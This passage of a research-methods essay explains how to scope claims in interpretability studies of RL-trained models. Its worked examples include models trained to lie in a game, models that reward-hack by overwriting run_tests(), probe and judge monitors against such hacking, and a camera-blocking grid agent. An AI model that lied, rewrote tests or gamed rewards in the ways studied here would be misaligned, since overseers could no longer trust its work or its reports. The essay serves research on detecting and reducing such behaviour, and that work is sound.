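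The effect also depended on the layer. In layers 8 and 16 of the instructed Gemma model, the two directions were almost identical and had similar effects. The ally-fitted direction worked better in layers 24 and 32, where the two had separated. In layer 40 they were even further apart, but neither had much effect.

Ablation did not show whether the models use the true bit. Removing one of these directions left behaviour unchanged, but a new probe fitted afterwards could still recover the bit perfectly, so the ablation hadn't removed the information.

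Two other studies found that information that can be read accurately from a model's activations may have little effect on its answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B into features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones.

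Ying and colleagues found that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along truth directions specific to one kind of data usually made it favour correct answers slightly more, while steering along a general truth direction had the opposite effect. But the test questions were all factual, and the general direction had also been fitted on flattery, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

### What the study covers

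The main results differ in how many runs support them.

| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.006 against 1.000 on rewarded Gemma with the letter code | Three training seeds |
| The same comparison on each other model | One run each |
| 0.080 against 0.986 under one prompt | One model with fixed weights and one reference prompt |
| 0.000 against at least 0.985 on Llama | Three seeds |
| No such difference in matched pairs | Three seeds each for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, two for Qwen2.5-32B |
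| Steering along the two directions | No repeats over training seeds reported |

In the comparisons between rewarded and instructed lying, a new seed gives a rewarded model new weights, but an instructed model keeps its weights and only gets new trials. The eight matched pairs therefore contain eight rewarded models but only three distinct instructed ones.

The three-seed result also covers only Gemma, the one model that learned the game under the original recipe, and three successes are too few to show how reliably that recipe produces the pattern. The single runs on Llama and Qwen make it less likely that the pattern is specific to Gemma, but they used different recipes, and one run can't show how often a recipe produces the pattern.

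Some missing records make the results harder to check. Jayabahu did not keep the exact numbers of test trials for each role and bit, so nobody can compute confidence intervals for the individual AUROCs in the letter game. Two records of a rewarded Llama model show the same trials and behaviour but different AUROCs for the ally-fitted probe, 0.815 and 0.881, and nothing explains the difference. The code and summary results are public, but the trained weights and activations are not, so an outsider would have to train new models.

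The game's prompt states the bit, so the probe fitted on both roles may be reading a copy of the input that has survived to the last layer. Even then, the result would refute the idea that the information was gone, but it would provide little evidence about what the model believes. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the positive result.

The version in which the model has to work out the bit partly addresses this problem. On an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance until layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, which is evidence against simple copying. But the instructed model lied in only about 55% of rival trials and answered correctly in 73% of ally trials. Three attempts to train a model on this version with reinforcement learning failed, so the study has no model that learned through rewards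 to lie reliably about something it had to work out. Bottman and Oblomkov have models closer to that description, but they tested a frozen probe on one small model and one kind of logic problem, without separate allies and rivals.

The answers are also single letters about a fact whose truth is known in advance. In a longer deceptive answer, a model might mix true and false statements or mislead by leaving something out, so there would be no single prescribed opposite of the truth. The sum-to-one identity would no longer apply, although a truth probe fitted only on honest answers could still be ambiguous.

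Jayabahu's main conclusion is only that a truth probe scoring below chance "does not, on its own, establish that truth information has been lost." The study didn't reproduce the earlier failures it cites, so Jayabahu doesn't claim that coinciding labels caused them. Jayabahu describes the positive result as "linear recoverability at the answer position, not preserved functional belief." The title, *The Truth Was Never Gone*, sounds broader, but Jayabahu explains that "truth" there means the secret bit and that the claim is about decoding it, not about what the model believes or uses.

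## Writing the claim as wide as the evidence allows

The title of Jayabahu's paper on lying is broader than its conclusion, so someone who reads only the title will overestimate what the experiments support. A researcher can avoid this by looking at what the study varied and working out how broad a claim that supports before writing the title.

### Four widths of claim

The claims in this table widen from one trained model to reinforcement learning in general. Any claim wider than a single checkpoint means that something holds in most runs, models or environments. With no failures, five successes are the fewest that put the 95% lower bound on the success rate above half.

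| Claim about | Example | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint on these inputs | "In this trained model, the direction detects answers that overwrite the tests." | One run, tested on problems that played no part in finding the direction |
| This recipe in this environment | "The direction detects overwriting in most runs of this recipe." | Success in five new runs out of five |
| This environment with other starting models | "Most models that learn to overwrite the tests here have such a direction." | Success in five starting models out of five, from several developers, with at least two runs each |
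| Reinforcement learning of this kind in general | "Models that learn to hack their reward usually have such a direction." | Success in five environments out of five, with different exploits and at least two starting models and two algorithms among them |

A plain LeetCode run costs about $40, so five new runs would cost about $200, and two runs on each of five starting models of similar size would cost about $400. The second run on each model helps show whether a failure comes from the model or the seed. Researchers don't choose starting models or environments at random, so five is only a guide for claims about them.

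A researcher with fewer runs can still report the count, as in "the direction worked in all three runs". One well-examined run may be enough to support a claim that something can happen. Every claim in the table also depends on the controls for wording and format.

The runs that support a detection claim should be counted separately from those that support a causal claim. Suppose a direction detects overwriting in five runs, but the researcher ablated it in only one. The detection claim then covers the training recipe, but "this direction drives overwriting" is a claim about one checkpoint. A sentence that combines the two claims should be no broader than the narrower one.

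### Filling in a scope statement

A scope statement records what a claim covers. The entries below are for an invented study of the coding model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B |
| Algorithm | GRPO, training an adapter for 200 steps |
| Environment | 992 LeetCode problems, with a run_tests() function that a solution can overwrite |
| Runs and how they were chosen | Two, both planned in advance; the researcher explored the first and fixed the criteria before examining the second; no others trained |
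| Inputs | Ten answers to each of 113 new problems, read at layer 20 on the last token of the answer |
| Surface controls passed | Beat ten placebo directions; still worked when honest answers contained a helper function |
| Causal test or readout only | Ablation reduced overwriting in the first run; readout only in the second |
| Not tried | Other exploits, other starting models, random rewards |

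The table can go in an appendix, but its main points should appear in the abstract. Two sentences are enough: "We found a direction in one GRPO run of Qwen3-4B and confirmed in a second run that it detects answers that overwrite run_tests(). Ablating it reduced overwriting in the first run, and we did not ablate it in the second."

### Constraints on generality

A scope statement describes what a researcher did, but readers also want to know where the researcher expects the result to hold. Psychologists have this problem too, since they often test students at one university and write about people in general. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper include a short statement that names the population the authors expect their result to cover and explains why. The explanation can be direct evidence or a theory, but Simons and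 colleagues would treat a claim based only on theory as not yet supported.

Authors who name a population commit to accepting tests on any part of it. If they name all adults, a study of any group of adults is a fair test. According to *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), it is often impossible to settle afterwards whether a new study was a direct replication, because people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly. For the coding model, a failure to replicate the finding in Llama would count against a claim about "models that learn to overwrite their tests" but not against a claim about runs of Qwen3-4B.

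The statement should also name the conditions that might break the finding. In one example from *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, bridge players overestimated how well they would do in each session, even though they remembered their past results accurately. The authors expected the same pattern in people who regularly play other games of skill against the same opponents, but warned that it might hold only in games that mix skill and luck, because luck affects any one session of bridge.

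Researchers have since published such statements, including for results they couldn't explain. *Generalizability is not optional* reports a study in rural Bangladesh and Indonesia that found no evidence of social discounting, the tendency to be less generous to people who are socially more distant. The researchers named rural, resource-scarce populations in Asia as the target population, but said the result surprised them and they could only speculate about when it would replicate.

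The proposed statement ends with a standard sentence saying that the authors have no reason to believe the results depend on anything else. This sentence keeps the list of conditions short, but authors can also write it without having considered what else might matter. In reinforcement learning, there are usually reasons to suspect other conditions, such as problem difficulty or prompt wording.

The claim about the coding model could read: "We expect this direction to detect overwriting in other runs of Qwen3-4B in this environment, because it did so in a second run. It is most likely to fail on exploits that need no extra function, such as memorising the example cases." A researcher trying to disprove the claim could then test it in an environment that allows such exploits.

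### Rewriting a claim about reward hacking

Wu and Tang describe their study of reward hacking as covering "a specific, well-controlled setting" and leave open whether the findings extend to larger models, other model families or hacks that don't rewrite the tests. They say they gave the models write access to the tests to make hacking easy to study, not because ordinary coding systems work that way.

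Their main experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose these models because they considered them part of the last generation before developers routinely trained such models with automatically checked rewards, so any hacking should have come from the new training. They computed the shortcut direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code and checked it on 20 more. In one pair, one sentence describes a worker closing support tickets without fixing anything, to get a better score, and the other describes the worker fixing the underlying problem.

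During training, they then reduced the reward of any answer that scored above its group's average along the direction. The more effective version of this penalty cut hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi, from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama, from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B, and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

The paper therefore makes three main claims, each with different evidence.

| Finding | What the researchers sampled | Widest claim supported |
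|---|---|---|
| Hacking attempts fail, recede, then return in a form that works | Five seeds for each of two models, in one environment | The recipe, for each of the two models |
| The shortcut direction separates hacks from other answers | The same two models, with no number of runs given | The checkpoints examined |
| Penalising answers along the direction reduces hacking | Four models, with no repeated runs reported | The checkpoints examined, in four models |

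Wu and Tang also found that the first finding can fail on easier problems. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi kept solving problems honestly and never reached the stage of successful hacking, though Llama still did. Both models reached that stage sooner when the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update was limited. Wu and Tang conclude that the models return to hacking when honest solutions earn too little reward. The constraints statement for the first finding should therefore mention easier problems.

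The evidence that the direction detects hacks has a different weakness. The researchers computed the direction from sentence pairs that contain no code, so the rewritten test function can't have influenced it. But every hack they tested contains such a function, and the direction may respond to the function rather than the hack. Their placebo directions don't rule this out, but adding a harmless test function to honest answers would test it.

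The researchers also don't make clear where they read the activations. They write that they used the last token of the prompt for the penalty, but all 16 answers to a problem share that prompt, so they would all get the same score and the penalty would have no effect. The scores presumably came from the answers, but a scope statement would have to specify which token.

The penalty's success in four models is encouraging. But a language-model judge that read only the text reduced hacking to 31.6% in Phi and 23.6% in Llama, so a large part of the benefit doesn't require access to the model's internals. Results with imperfect monitors can vary greatly between seeds, so without repeated runs, the remaining difference between the penalty and the judge could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't test the penalty with an unrelated direction, so the result doesn't show that the direction's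 connection to the idea of a shortcut matters.

The paper's subtitle is "Understanding and Mitigating Reward Hacking via Representation Engineering". The abstract already refers to "both studied models" when it describes the three stages, but it then calls the shortcut direction "an effective representational proxy for detection" without naming the kind of hack. A version that matches the evidence could read:

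- **Title:** "A Shortcut Direction Detects Test Rewriting in Two Small Models Trained on LeetCode"
- **Abstract:** "In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B trained with GRPO, a direction computed from sentences about taking shortcuts separated answers that rewrote the tests from other answers far better than directions for verbosity, formality and code style did."
- **Limitations:** "We repeated only the behavioural analysis across seeds, and we did not test honest answers that contain a test function. Detection is most likely to fail on hacks that leave the tests alone."

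The new title is less exciting, but it tells a reader what kind of hack the direction has detected and in which models.

### Rewriting a claim about features

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, ask why reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves answers to other questions. In their limitations, they write that their method may miss important internal structure and that their interventions don't show how to design better training. They don't discuss how many runs they trained or whether the result depends on the mathematics data.

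Researchers trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems, one with reinforcement learning and one with supervised training. They compared the models using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several models. Supervised training produced many features specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The researchers saw the same contrast in a Llama model and called it "not model-specific but broadly applicable across architectures". Three starting models and one set of training problems are not enough evidence for that claim.

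Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain the improvement on other questions. For each of five benchmarks, they selected the questions that the reinforcement-learning model answered correctly and the starting model answered wrongly. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five sets, which left 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these features off made the trained models get 14% to 46% of the selected questions wrong, and forcing them on made the starting models get 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions right.

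This is an intervention, so it is stronger than a readout, but the choice of questions favours the expected result. The trained model had answered all of them correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score. The starting model had answered all of them wrongly, so any disturbance could only raise its score. If a model switches at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three options, it will be right a third of the time, and eight of the ten gains were 38% or less. The researchers also found effects in the expected direction on two benchmarks they hadn't used to choose the features, but the main text reports no comparison with random features. A narrower version could read:

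- **Title:** "Features Linked to Broader Gains in Two Qwen Models Trained on Mathematics"
- **Abstract:** "Switching off 50 features in one model and 16 in another reversed 14% to 46% of the answers that only the trained models had got right."
- **Limitations:** "Without a comparison with random features, we cannot tell how much of this effect comes from disturbing the model. We do not know whether another run would strengthen the same features."

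### Good wording and common slips

Some papers already state their scope well. Lyu and colleagues write in their limitations that they studied "one 1.5B policy trained with GRPO for 300 steps" on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and that the 12 main runs in which hacking took over started from only three checkpoints. They add that their easy and hard problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason that hacking appeared only on the hard ones. They also disclose a failure in the abstract, where they report that predictions held in three of four runs with a blocked exploit.

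But the abstract also says, without naming the model, that the first loophole exploited in GRPO "can be predicted before training." Adding "for a 1.5B model on mathematics problems" would fix this.

Heath (2026) states the scope of *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* early. The study uses a simulated agent that moves on a small grid and can block a camera and collect its reward twice. Heath warns in the introduction that the new experiments are short pilot runs in one environment, and a section after the results is headed "What These Results Do Not Establish". The best agent trained with a learned overseer had a reward-hacking rate of zero, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, and says that most of the results come from a single seed.

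The most common slip is to write "RL causes" when the evidence supports only "in this run, training was followed by". *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review, distinguishes two ways to widen a claim. Researchers may study 100 American smokers and draw a conclusion about smokers in general, or they may study only American men who smoke and describe the sample simply as "smokers". An interpretability researcher makes the first mistake by writing "RL gives models a cheating direction" after one run, and the second by writing "deceptive answers" for answers that redefine a function. Stating the result in the past tense and naming the model in the same sentence makes both mistakes harder.

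Another mistake is to state a limit only at the end of a paper. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a set of features that some Qwen models need for arithmetic. In the appendix, they carefully describe its role as established "in the studied models, not as a universal reasoning circuit". They also say there that their ablations gave clear results in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion. They leave both limits out of the abstract, where they draw conclusions about reinforcement learning in general. Limits are even less convincing when they first appear after a failed replication. The blog post *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences* complains about authors who only then "suddenly remember all the conditions on generality".

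The hardest slip for readers to detect is reporting a second seed only when it agrees with the first. Suppose an effect appears in half of all runs, and many researchers who saw it in their first run each train another. If they report the second run only when it agrees, about half of their papers will report two successes out of two, and the rest will report one out of one. None will mention that about half of the second runs failed.

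Psychologists had this problem when researchers could choose which measurements to report. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall running experiments, as a demonstration, on whether listening to a song could change a person's age, and the experiments "worked". They proposed requiring authors to say how they decided on the sample size and to report all their measures. For a training study, this means listing every run, including any that crashed or gave conflicting results, and saying when the researcher decided to stop. Du and colleagues similarly kept an analysis they had replaced in their appendix and explained what was wrong with it. It had suggested that steering was useless or harmful, because they had steered the model too strongly and used a score that ignored formatting.

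### Objections to narrow claims

Researchers who work on large models may be unable to get more seeds, because few developers release several runs and repeating a frontier model's training run could be very expensive. Trott accepts that this makes generalisation hard to study, but argues that the question is no less important. Not every study needs every comparison. For instance, someone who asks whether a mechanism sits in the same layer in different seeds doesn't need checkpoints from throughout training. Trott thinks closing the gap fully will probably take coordination between institutions.

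Being unable to afford more runs doesn't make a single run stronger evidence. A researcher with one run of a large model can still make a claim about that model, and this may be what matters most if many people use it. Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, which considers what would follow if mechanisms mostly didn't carry over between models. Researchers would then have to focus on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Cost is a weaker excuse for small models, since the main runs by Lyu and colleagues took an average of 4.8 hours on one graphics card.

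Others object that narrow claims are useless, or at least hard to publish. Editors and readers prefer broad results, and an author who limits their claims may lose out to others who don't. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* therefore proposes that journals require the statement from everyone. It also argues that the usual practice of claiming generality first and finding the limits later has failed, because strong claims tend to persist despite evidence against them.

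A narrow claim also has practical uses. A company that wants to monitor one model for test rewriting needs a probe that works on that model, and it can learn whether it has one from a claim about that checkpoint. Because the claim covers only that checkpoint, the company also knows to check the probe again if it retrains the model.

A claim can be too narrow. If five seeds in each of two models agree, describing the result as "an observation in one run" would hide evidence and might lead others to repeat the work. Researchers can also propose a broader hypothesis if they label it as one. A statement such as "We expect other models to show the same pattern, but have tested only two" is useful to someone planning the next study.

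A third objection is that single cases have founded whole fields. In the 1950s, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M., who afterwards couldn't form lasting memories of new events but could still learn new motor skills. That one case showed that a person can lose one kind of learning and keep the other, and it shaped decades of research on memory.

The case was so valuable because researchers concluded only what one patient could show. One patient can show that two abilities are separable, just as one training run can show that a model can learn to cheat without instructions. Researchers needed other patients and experiments to show which parts of the brain matter in people generally. In interpretability, induction heads became a candidate for a general mechanism after researchers found them in models of many sizes.

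### A checklist for reviewers

1. What is the widest claim in the title and abstract, and which runs, starting models and environments support it?
2. Does the paper list every run, including failures, and explain how the researchers chose the number?
3. Did the researchers fix the layer, direction and criteria before they examined the run that confirms the finding?
4. Could a classifier that reads only the text, or a direction for an obvious surface cue, do as well?
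5. If the paper says "drives" or "causes", in how many runs did the researchers intervene, and did they compare the effect with placebo directions?
6. If the paper says that training created or strengthened something, did the models from before and after training read the same texts?
7. Do the authors name the population they expect the finding to cover and the condition most likely to break it?
8. Does each important limit appear next to the claim it affects?
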